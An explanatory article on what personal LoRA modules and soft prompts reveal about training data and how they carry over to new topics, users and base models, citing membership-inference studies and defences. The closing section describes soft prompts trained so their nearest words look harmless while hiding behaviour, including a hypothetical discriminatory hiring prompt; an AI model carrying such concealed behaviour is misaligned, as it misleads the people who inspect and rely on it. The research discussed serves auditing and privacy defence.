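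## What do these modules reveal about their training data?

Switching the reader's module on and off shows how it changes the model's answers. Anyone who has the module file can make the same comparison to test whether a particular question and answer were among her training pairs.

### How a membership test works

Training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text. A record's loss, the average negative log-probability of its tokens, therefore tends to be unusually low if the record was in the training set. The simplest membership test computes a record's loss and labels the record a member if the loss is below a threshold.

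But loss is also low for text that is easy to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question the reader once asked about her employer has a loss of 2.4 with her module on and 3.1 with it off. An attacker couldn't tell from the 2.4 alone whether the loss was low for such a question, but a drop of that size would suggest that the module was trained on it. A proverb might score 1.2 both times. The public base model thus provides a baseline for any text. A LoRA file is useless without its base model and usually names it, so the attacker knows which baseline to use.

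A module's small size does little to protect its training data. Her 300 pairs contain about 60,000 tokens of answers, which would take about a million bits to store at 17 bits per token. A rank-8 module on Llama 3.1 8B has room for 42 million bits, assuming two bits per trained number, the estimate behind Thinking Machines Lab's argument about rank 1. Training may not store the text, even though it would fit.

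### Why false alarms matter

Researchers often summarise a membership test by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Because the AUC averages over all members, it can hide serious exposure of some of them. A test that identifies one member in ten with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUC of only 0.55.

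A more useful measure is the share of members a test catches when it wrongly flags only 1% or 0.1% of non-members. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) measured this after full fine-tuning and after rank-16 LoRA on the same news articles. Its test uses only the positions where the trained model still ranks another token above the correct one, because training raises the correct token's probability most there. The score compares the total rise in the correct tokens' log-probability at these positions with the total fall, relative to the base model.

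| Model | Full fine-tuning, 1% false alarms | LoRA, 1% false alarms | Full fine-tuning, 0.1% false alarms | LoRA, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate records, of which 100 were in the training set. Against the Llama LoRA module, the test with 1% false alarms would flag about 18 members and 99 non-members, so most of the flagged records would not be from the training set. Against the fully fine-tuned model, the stricter test, with 0.1% false alarms, would flag about 98 members and 10 non-members, so about 90% of the flagged records would be from the training set.

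LoRA's advantage varies with the data. On a different collection of news items, the same test correctly identified 46.7% of the items used to train a Llama 2 LoRA module, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning may come partly from learning less. *JUMP* (2026) reports tests on diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing one token after another. Larger LoRA modules predicted unseen text better, but the attack's AUC also rose, from 0.512 to 0.675. With full fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.938.

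LoRA probably doesn't memorise less only because it learns less. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) found that LoRA memorised significantly less than full fine-tuning while still performing well on the task. In federated learning, *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten with a negligible loss of accuracy. Some memorisation remained, however, and it was much greater when the training data contained duplicates. A module can therefore still memorise some of the training data even when the raw data stays on each person's device.

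### LoRA-Leak: fifteen tests

In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) used fifteen membership tests to try to tell 512 examples that were in a LoRA module's training data from 512 that were not. The fifteen included five existing tests that they improved by using the base model as a reference. They trained rank-4 modules for three passes through 8,000 to 10,000 examples of news classification, chatbot conversations or medical exam questions.

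The table gives the AUC of the best test against Llama 2 7B, along with the effect of three defences:

| Training | News | Conversations | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, tests without the base model | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| Ordinary LoRA, tests using the base model | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| 95% dropout | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.691 |
| No LoRA on two of the three feed-forward matrices | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 |
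| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.527 |

The base model was a better reference than models trained specially for the purpose, and using it spares an attacker from training one. Modules on smaller base models leaked less, with no AUC above 0.603 for GPT-2 XL. More training greatly increased the leakage, and after ten passes through the data the best AUC could approach 1.

Dropout randomly switches off part of the module at each training step, which makes it harder to memorise particular examples. Even with a dropout rate of 95%, the Llama models predicted new text almost as well as they did without it. Not adapting the two feed-forward matrices that widen the vectors ("up" and "gate") also helped, though performance fell slightly on news and conversations and moderately on medical questions. Ran and colleagues consider these the only two practical defences. Weight decay, which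 penalises large weights, made no difference. With differential privacy, the tests did little better than guessing, but the models became noticeably worse and training took 7 to 31 times as long.

Leaving out those matrices goes against Thinking Machines Lab's advice to adapt the feed-forward layers, so dropout seems the better choice for most people. The study reports only AUC, so it doesn't show whether either defence protects the few most exposed records.

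### Soft prompts and examples in the prompt

An earlier comparison suggested that modules hardly leak at all. In *Last One Standing*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared LoRA, soft prompts and in-context learning, which places a few training examples directly in the prompt. They used GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and the first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and adjusted the training so that the three methods performed about equally well. When GPT-2 XL was used to sort encyclopedia entries, an attacker with a 1% false-alarm rate identified 52% of the in-context examples, but only 1.0% of the training examples for LoRA and 1.1% for soft prompts, which is no better than guessing.

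In-context learning was the most vulnerable to the attack, partly because the prompt held only four examples, while the modules had learned from hundreds. With eight examples in the prompt, the attack worked less well. The attack used only the loss and did not compare it with the base model's loss, so it probably underestimated what the modules reveal. A person who pastes old conversations into a prompt still has reason to care who else can query the model with that prompt.

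Later tests of soft prompts also found weak leakage. Ran and colleagues trained 20 soft tokens on the news task and reached an AUC of 0.546 with the base model as reference, compared with 0.765 for LoRA. They don't report how well the soft prompt learned the task, so the low AUC could reflect poor learning. In *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured an AUC of 0.561 for a soft prompt that classifies film reviews.

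Nobody appears to have published a membership test of a soft prompt trained on preferences. The results on classification are encouraging, but LoRA modules leak more about preference pairs than about other training data.

### Preference pairs are easier to recognise

DPO widens the gap between the log-ratios of the two responses in a preference pair. An attacker who has a candidate pair can compute this gap by running the model with the module on and off. If the gap is unusually wide, the pair was probably in the training set.

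Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, built a test on this idea, using LoRA for all their training. For Mistral 7B trained with DPO on pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange question sites, the AUC was 0.93 for whole pairs and 0.80 for the preferred answers alone. With PPO, the AUC for whole pairs was 0.52. PPO's final model trains on scores from a reward model, and only the reward model trains on the pairs. The PPO model also earned higher average rewards than the DPO model, so its lower leakage wasn't simply a result of learning less. But Feng and colleagues attacked only the final model, and the reward model might still expose the pairs.

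DPO leaked far less when the preference was simple. In a task where the preferred film review was always the more positive one, the AUC for Mistral 7B was 0.56. The model learned this rule almost immediately and could apply it to unseen pairs too, so the training pairs didn't stand out. The reader's preference for short answers without flattery is also simple, so her data should leak less too, though a choice that breaks her usual pattern would be easier to detect.

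A module can reveal that a pair was in its training data after a single pass over that pair. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) trained a rank-8 module on Gemma 2 2B with DPO for 100 steps. The module apparently saw most of its training pairs only once, yet the AUC was 0.804.

Yang and colleagues then added pairs in which the preferred answer withholds a made-up private identifier and the other reveals it. The AUC fell to between 0.596 and 0.629. The added pairs closely resemble one another, so training on some of them probably widens the gap for unseen ones too. That would make members and non-members in the mixed test harder to tell apart, so the AUC could fall even if the original pairs became no safer. When they tested each type of pair separately, the improvement was uneven. Each run had at most 100 members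 to detect, and each setting had only three runs.

### A personal module is a record of its owner

Deleting the reader's conversations doesn't delete what her module learned from them. Someone who obtains the module file can still run membership tests on it. They can also learn her tastes without any of her text, by asking the model a range of questions with the module on and off and comparing the answers. That is harmless if the module only shortens answers, but a module trained on her choices between answers about politics or health can reveal much more.

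Storing less for each user reduces this risk but does not remove it. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) replaces each user's module with a code of eight numbers, which adjusts parts that all users share. Eight 16-bit numbers hold 128 bits, too few to record 300 separate choices. The code can still describe a person's taste, and the paper states that both the codes and the shared parts need access controls and privacy safeguards.

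Sharing also makes deletion harder. If the reader has a separate LoRA module, deleting the file removes everything it learned from her, and removing one embarrassing pair requires only a short retraining. But if her soft prompt is a mixture of components trained on everyone's choices, as in P-RLHF, deleting her ten weights doesn't remove her influence on those components.

LoRA weights can reveal how much data they were trained on. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) studied modules for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Modules trained on fewer images had larger weights, probably because they overfitted faster. The researchers trained sample modules on datasets of known size, then compared their singular values with those of an unknown module. For datasets of one to six images, the estimates were off by an average of 0.36 images. Nobody has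 shown that this works for language models, and it may depend on knowing the training settings. For a personal module, the dataset's size would hint at how much its owner had used the service.

### Adding noise during training

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about a single record. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a tiny δ. A membership test with a 1% false-alarm rate can then catch at most about 2.7% of training-set members if ε = 1, and about 20% if ε = 3. At ε = 6, the limit is above 99%.

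Engineers usually achieve this by changing each training step:

1. The software computes a separate gradient for each record.
2. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, so that no record can have a large influence.
3. It averages the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the limit.

LoRA complicates the last step. If the noise added to B is E_B and the noise added to A is E_A, the module becomes:

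(B + E_B)(A + E_A) = BA + B E_A + E_B A + E_B E_A

Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves BA unchanged, but makes the term B E_A ten times as large. The damage from the noise thus depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *PRISM*, introduce an optimiser that limits and adds noise to the change in the product BA instead. (It has no connection with the PRISM preference dataset.) They trained LoRA modules on Gemma 3 4B and averaged the scores on 12 tests of language and mathematics:

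| Optimiser | No privacy | ε = 6 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.752 | 0.641 | 0.634 |
| LoRA+ | 0.769 | 0.674 | 0.665 |
| LoRA-RITE | 0.782 | 0.490 | 0.462 |
| PRISM | 0.737 | 0.690 | 0.680 |

PRISM scored highest with privacy but took about twice as long per step. Privacy lowers the score by more than PRISM's own row shows, because someone who didn't need it could use LoRA-RITE. LoRA-RITE scored 0.782 without privacy and PRISM scored 0.680 with it, so the guarantee at ε = 3 lowers the score by about 10 points.

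Known attacks tend to fail even when the differential privacy guarantee is weak. At ε = 10 the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, yet the fifteen tests in *LoRA-Leak* did little better than guessing. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a much stricter setting, ε = 0.01, lowered the attack's AUC from 0.850 to 0.497. A company worried only about current attacks could therefore add less noise than a strong guarantee requires, at the risk that someone invents a better attack.

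A company can also apply the noise before it trains the chatbot. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, fit small reward models to private pairs with differential privacy. A language model then answers public questions, and the reward models pick the better and worse answers to form new pairs. With ε = 2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs won 56.5% of comparisons, compared with 37.0% when trained on the real pairs. The higher win rate may only reflect better-written synthetic answers. A company can use this method to train any number of modules without using the private pairs again.

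These methods suit a module trained on many people's data. The usual guarantee covers a single record and weakens in proportion to the number of records it has to cover. If each of the reader's 300 pairs has ε = 3, the guarantee for all of them together is ε = 900, which is no protection. A guarantee strong enough to hide the whole set would also prevent the module from learning her dislike of flattery, which is its purpose. For a personal module, controlling who can load the file matters more.

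## Does the preference carry over to new topics, people and base models?

The reader's 300 pairs are all about her reports, she made all the choices herself, and her module was trained with Llama 3.1 8B. She may later ask about tax law, a colleague may want the same service, and her provider may replace the model.

### New topics

Freezing the base model might help a module cope with new topics, because the module can memorise few quirks of its training examples. In 2021, Lester and colleagues tested this by training T5 to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, with either a soft prompt or full fine-tuning, and then trying it on other question-answering datasets without further training. The scores measure how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones.

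| Questions about | Full fine-tuning | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (the training collection) | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| School exam texts | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| Wikipedia (second collection) | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| Film plots | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia (third collection) | 68.9 | 67.1 |

Across the six new collections, the soft prompt averages 2 points higher than full fine-tuning, but the textbook questions account for the whole lead. Without them, full fine-tuning is ahead by 0.1 points. In a second test, T5 was trained to spot duplicate questions on Quora and then tested on spotting paraphrases in news articles. It was right 76.3% of the time with a soft prompt and 73.1% with full fine-tuning. When the two tasks were swapped, the methods were nearly equal. Soft prompts carried over at least as well as full fine-tuning, but not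 reliably better.

In *How Much is Too Much?*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at ranks from 8 to 128. On general knowledge questions like those in the training data, rank hardly mattered, and LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 4 to 5 points. However, they kept the learning rate constant, which may have disadvantaged full fine-tuning. On school mathematics, Qwen scored 66.9% at rank 8, 75.0% at rank 64 and 70.1% at rank 128.

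They also tested the LoRA models on other subjects, though without a comparison with full fine-tuning:

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Law | 34.3% → 58.2% | 49.5% → 63.9% |
| Medicine | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.7% → 74.4% | 58.3% → 77.5% |
| Medicine | Mathematics (MathQA) | 31.2% → 21.0% | 26.0% → 28.4% |
| GSM8K | Medicine | 45.5% → 46.5% | 11.3% → 26.6% |
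| GSM8K | Law | 34.3% → 34.5% | 49.5% → 57.0% |
| GSM8K | MathQA | 31.2% → 22.3% | 26.0% → 32.7% |

The gains in law seem likelier to come mostly from learning how to format an answer than from the abstract skills that Rathore and colleagues think LoRA learned. Before training, Qwen got 11.3% on medical multiple-choice questions, less than half the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have answered in a form that the scoring program rejected. Training on medicine also raised its GSM8K score to 77.5%, higher than that of any version trained on GSM8K itself.

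If so, the result is encouraging for preferences like the reader's, since brevity is also a matter of form. But Llama got worse at mathematics, which shows that a module can damage skills in subjects its training data didn't cover.

A high rank may add to that risk. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), LoRA modules at ranks 16, 32 and 64 all scored about 41.4 on material unlike the training data, while a rank-128 module scored 38.9. On material similar to the training data, it scored only about 1 point below the best module.

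All these modules learned from correct answers rather than preferences. The closest evidence from preference training is PRISM-X, where the trained models kept their lead on a subject the original study had not assigned.

In long conversations, LoRA should keep its effect better than a soft prompt, whose share of attention shrinks as the text grows. A preference with several steps, such as "ask what I'm worried about, then suggest one change at a time", may be harder to train with LoRA. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning beat LoRA at every rank on multi-step procedures in three domains, including travel and insurance.

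The paper's explanation is that the required changes are too complex for LoRA. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the best possible rank-128 copy of full fine-tuning's changes would capture only 42.5% of their squared size. But a module doesn't have to copy those changes, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. If complexity were the problem, higher ranks should also do better, but on the travel task LoRA's score fell from 3.69 to 3.10 as the rank rose. This suggests that poor training settings were at least part of the problem.

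### A module from a description

A new user normally has to wait while a server trains a module. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, avoid this with a second network that writes the module. A network that outputs another network's weights is called a hypernetwork. Their method, Profile-to-PEFT, has four steps:

1. The base model summarises the user's history, and the software adds the two past items most relevant to the current question.
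2. A frozen embedding model turns this text into a single vector.
3. For each matrix that needs a LoRA module, the software attaches trained vectors indicating the type of matrix and its layer.
4. The hypernetwork turns the combined vector into the matrices A and B, here at rank 8.

During training, the hypernetwork generates a module from a person's earlier history. The frozen base model, Qwen2.5 7B, then uses the module to predict what that person wrote or chose later. The prediction error propagates back through the base model and the generated matrices to the hypernetwork, which learns to generate better modules for many people.

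Tan and colleagues tested it on people who were not in the training data. In the harder test, they chose the people whose profiles were least like those in training:

| Method | Classification accuracy | Word overlap in writing | Average error in product ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 53.2% | 0.211 | 0.465 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 57.5% | 0.246 | 0.290 |
| One LoRA for everyone | 53.6% | 0.221 | 0.410 |
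| Separate training for each user (OPPU) | 52.8% | 0.226 | 0.198 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 58.1% | 0.243 | 0.258 |

Profile-to-PEFT did about as well overall as placing the whole history in the prompt, and each answer took 29 milliseconds instead of 393. OPPU was clearly better than Profile-to-PEFT only at predicting ratings. In the easier test, on randomly chosen people, Profile-to-PEFT scored 0.244 in writing and OPPU scored 0.221, but the difference came from one task, paraphrasing tweets. Both methods averaged 0.205 on the other five writing tasks.

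It is unclear how much of the gain is specific to the individual user. Shuffling the profiles lowered classification accuracy from 58.1% to 53.5%, about the level without personalisation, but accuracy was still 57.0% with a random user's profile.

The time savings are clearer. Training the hypernetwork took 27,167 seconds, or about seven and a half hours. After that, generating each module took 0.57 seconds, compared with 20.4 for training a LoRA module with OPPU. Tan and colleagues calculate that the hypernetwork takes less total time than OPPU after about 1,450 users. At these rates, a million modules would take about 170 hours with the hypernetwork and 5,700 with OPPU.

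These figures assume one module per user. The method as described would generate a new module for every question, because the two retrieved items depend on the question. An operator could avoid this by using the summary alone, but that lowered accuracy to 56.2% and raised the rating error to 0.304.

Like OPPU, the hypernetwork learned to imitate people's histories, not to give them the answers they prefer, and each history covered a single task.

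### Ten answers from a new user

Someone without a history can answer a few questions instead. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of shared scores:

r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x, y)

The base functions φ score an answer on traits that matter to people, and the weights λ describe one person's preferences. The software learns both from many users' choices. For a new user, it fits only the weights, using the Bradley-Terry model and a penalty on large weights. On PRISM data, using more than about six base functions brought little improvement.

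Choosing questions well reduces how many the reader has to answer. Suppose one base function measures brevity and another warmth. If the reader has already chosen between short and long answers several times, another such pair would add little information, so the software shows her two answers of similar length that differ in warmth. In general, it looks for the pair where her choice is hardest to predict, given the remaining uncertainty about her weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

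On PRISM prompts, with language models simulating the users, personalised responses won 76.7% of comparisons against ordinary ones after five answers from a user and 80.2% after ten. Responses based on instructions the PRISM participants had written won 61.9%. PRISM-X showed that simulated users represent individuals poorly, so a smaller test with real people is more informative. Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to make 15 choices each, then compared personalised responses with GPT-4o's usual ones. The volunteers preferred the personalised responses 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%.

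That result doesn't show how much the individual weights contributed. If most volunteers liked, say, more concise answers, a single set of average weights might also have beaten GPT-4o. A better control would have given each volunteer answers based on someone else's weights.

This method steers the model during generation or picks the best of several answers, without training a module for the user. But the ten weights in P-RLHF have the same structure, so a similar questionnaire could give a new user a personal mixture of soft prompts instead of the generic one.

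Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep the weighted sum but also train the starting weights. They repeatedly adapt the weights to a few of a user's choices, test them on that user's other choices, and adjust the starting weights so the next adaptation works better. They emphasize users whose tastes are hard to learn, since starting weights that suit the average user could work poorly for someone like the reader.

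### Why the training users have to differ

Ten answers can't identify a taste that the shared functions don't represent. Suppose the training data come from two people whose weights for brevity and warmth are (1, 1) and (2, 2). Each person weights the two traits equally, so their choices reveal only the sum of the two scores. The reader likes brevity and dislikes warmth, so her weights are (1, −1). The training data didn't require the system to separate the two traits, and asking her more questions can't fix this unless the base functions change. A third training user with weights (1, 0) would have provided the missing information.

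Kang (2026) formalizes this idea as a theorem in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. The users' weights must cover every direction in trait space that could change which answer is best for someone. This holds if the average of λλᵀ over the users has full rank as a J × J matrix. In the two-user example, the matrix has only rank 1.

The theorem concerns regret, the reward that users lose when the system's top-ranked answer isn't their favourite. If the users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If they aren't, the worst-case regret of any method in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions, a lower bound that doubles between a thousand and a million interactions.

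The proof assumes a fixed, finite group of users and a clear gap between each person's best and second-best answers, so it doesn't directly cover newcomers, though a newcomer's few answers are useful only if the base functions are already accurate from earlier users. Kang's evidence comes from simulations with diverse users, in which most mistakes occurred early.

In Profile-to-PEFT's tests on real data, F1 (a combined measure of classification quality) for unusual users rose from about 0.51 to 0.56 when Tan and colleagues drew the training users from 50 groups of similar people instead of 10. Using five times as many users made hardly any difference. This suggests that a company that wants to serve people with rare tastes would gain more from recruiting more varied users than from recruiting more of the same kind.

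### New base models

A module often can't be loaded into another model because the sizes don't match. A soft prompt for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 columns, and many models use vectors of a different width.

Matching widths aren't enough for a soft prompt or LoRA to carry over to another model. Suppose an engineer swaps entries 7 and 2,000 in every vector inside Llama and rearranges all the matrices to match. The new model gives exactly the same answers as the old one. But the reader's soft prompt still has its numbers in the old positions, so it now has a different effect. The same is true of LoRA, whose matrix A reads from particular positions and whose matrix B writes to them. Separately trained models differ by far more than one swap.

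A model updated from an older one's weights may keep much of the same arrangement. A module trained on the older model might then partly work on the new one, which makes a fault harder to notice. Such a mismatch may explain why the module that Aharon and colleagues merged into Llama 3.1 was harmful, since its file listed Llama 3 as its base.

Apple let developers train LoRA adapters for its on-device language model, each about 160 megabytes. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page, each version of the training toolkit matched a specific range of operating system versions, and developers had to train a separate adapter for each toolkit version. Apple advised them to try better prompts first, partly because retraining took work.

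The last toolkit doesn't work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. A developer who asked about a replacement in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* was told that Apple no longer supports adapters as of that version. The new on-device models are also very different. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) describes them as custom-built and distilled from Google's Gemini models. The reply gives no reason for dropping adapters, so the burden of repeated retraining is only a possible explanation.

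It is therefore safest to keep the training data, because a provider can use the reader's pairs to train a new module for any later model. Doing this for a million users would be expensive, but a hypernetwork could reduce the cost. The provider would retrain the hypernetwork once for each new base model, then use it to regenerate every user's module from their profile.

A preference can also be kept outside the main model, in a separate reward model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their base functions on a small Qwen model and used them to personalise GPT-4o's answers. The two models don't need the same internal structure because the reward model takes ordinary text as input. The drawback is that every answer requires extra computation.

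### Why a soft prompt's nearest words can mislead

One way to move a soft prompt to a new model would be to translate it into words, usually by replacing each trained vector with the vocabulary word whose embedding is closest. Lester and colleagues found that these words didn't form a readable instruction in sequence, though they often fell into sensible groups, such as "technology", "technologies" and "technological". When the prompt was trained on one set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of them on science and nature, words like "science" and "engineering" appeared often.

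Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can be completely wrong. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The training loss had two parts:

loss = error on the task + γ × distance from a chosen text's embeddings

The constant γ sets how close the vectors must stay to the text. Khashabi and colleagues tried 62 texts unrelated to the tasks, including instructions for other jobs and random sentences. On average, the words nearest the vectors matched at least 94% of the chosen text on four of the five tasks, while accuracy fell by 2% or less compared with an unrestricted soft prompt. One soft prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Descriptions of the actual task worked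 no better than irrelevant text.

This is possible because many vectors share the same nearest word. If "brief" has the embedding (1, 0) and "long" has (0, 1), then (1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.5) are both nearest to "brief". The model's many layers can turn such differences into very different answers. The effect was stronger in larger models, where the loss of accuracy on film reviews fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

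Khashabi and colleagues deliberately trained their soft prompts to be misleading, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary soft prompts mislead. It does show that a plausible reading isn't evidence of what a soft prompt does. If the reader's soft prompt started as "Answer briefly and don't compliment me", its nearest words could still be the same after training, even if it had also learned to leave out important warnings. Copying those words into another model would then carry over her original instruction but not what training had added.

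The same weakness could hide harmful behavior. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company selling a soft prompt that ranks job applicants but discriminates against a minority. The company reassures customers by showing them the words nearest to the prompt, which look harmless. Customers who test the prompt on a few applications could miss the discrimination if no applications come from that minority.
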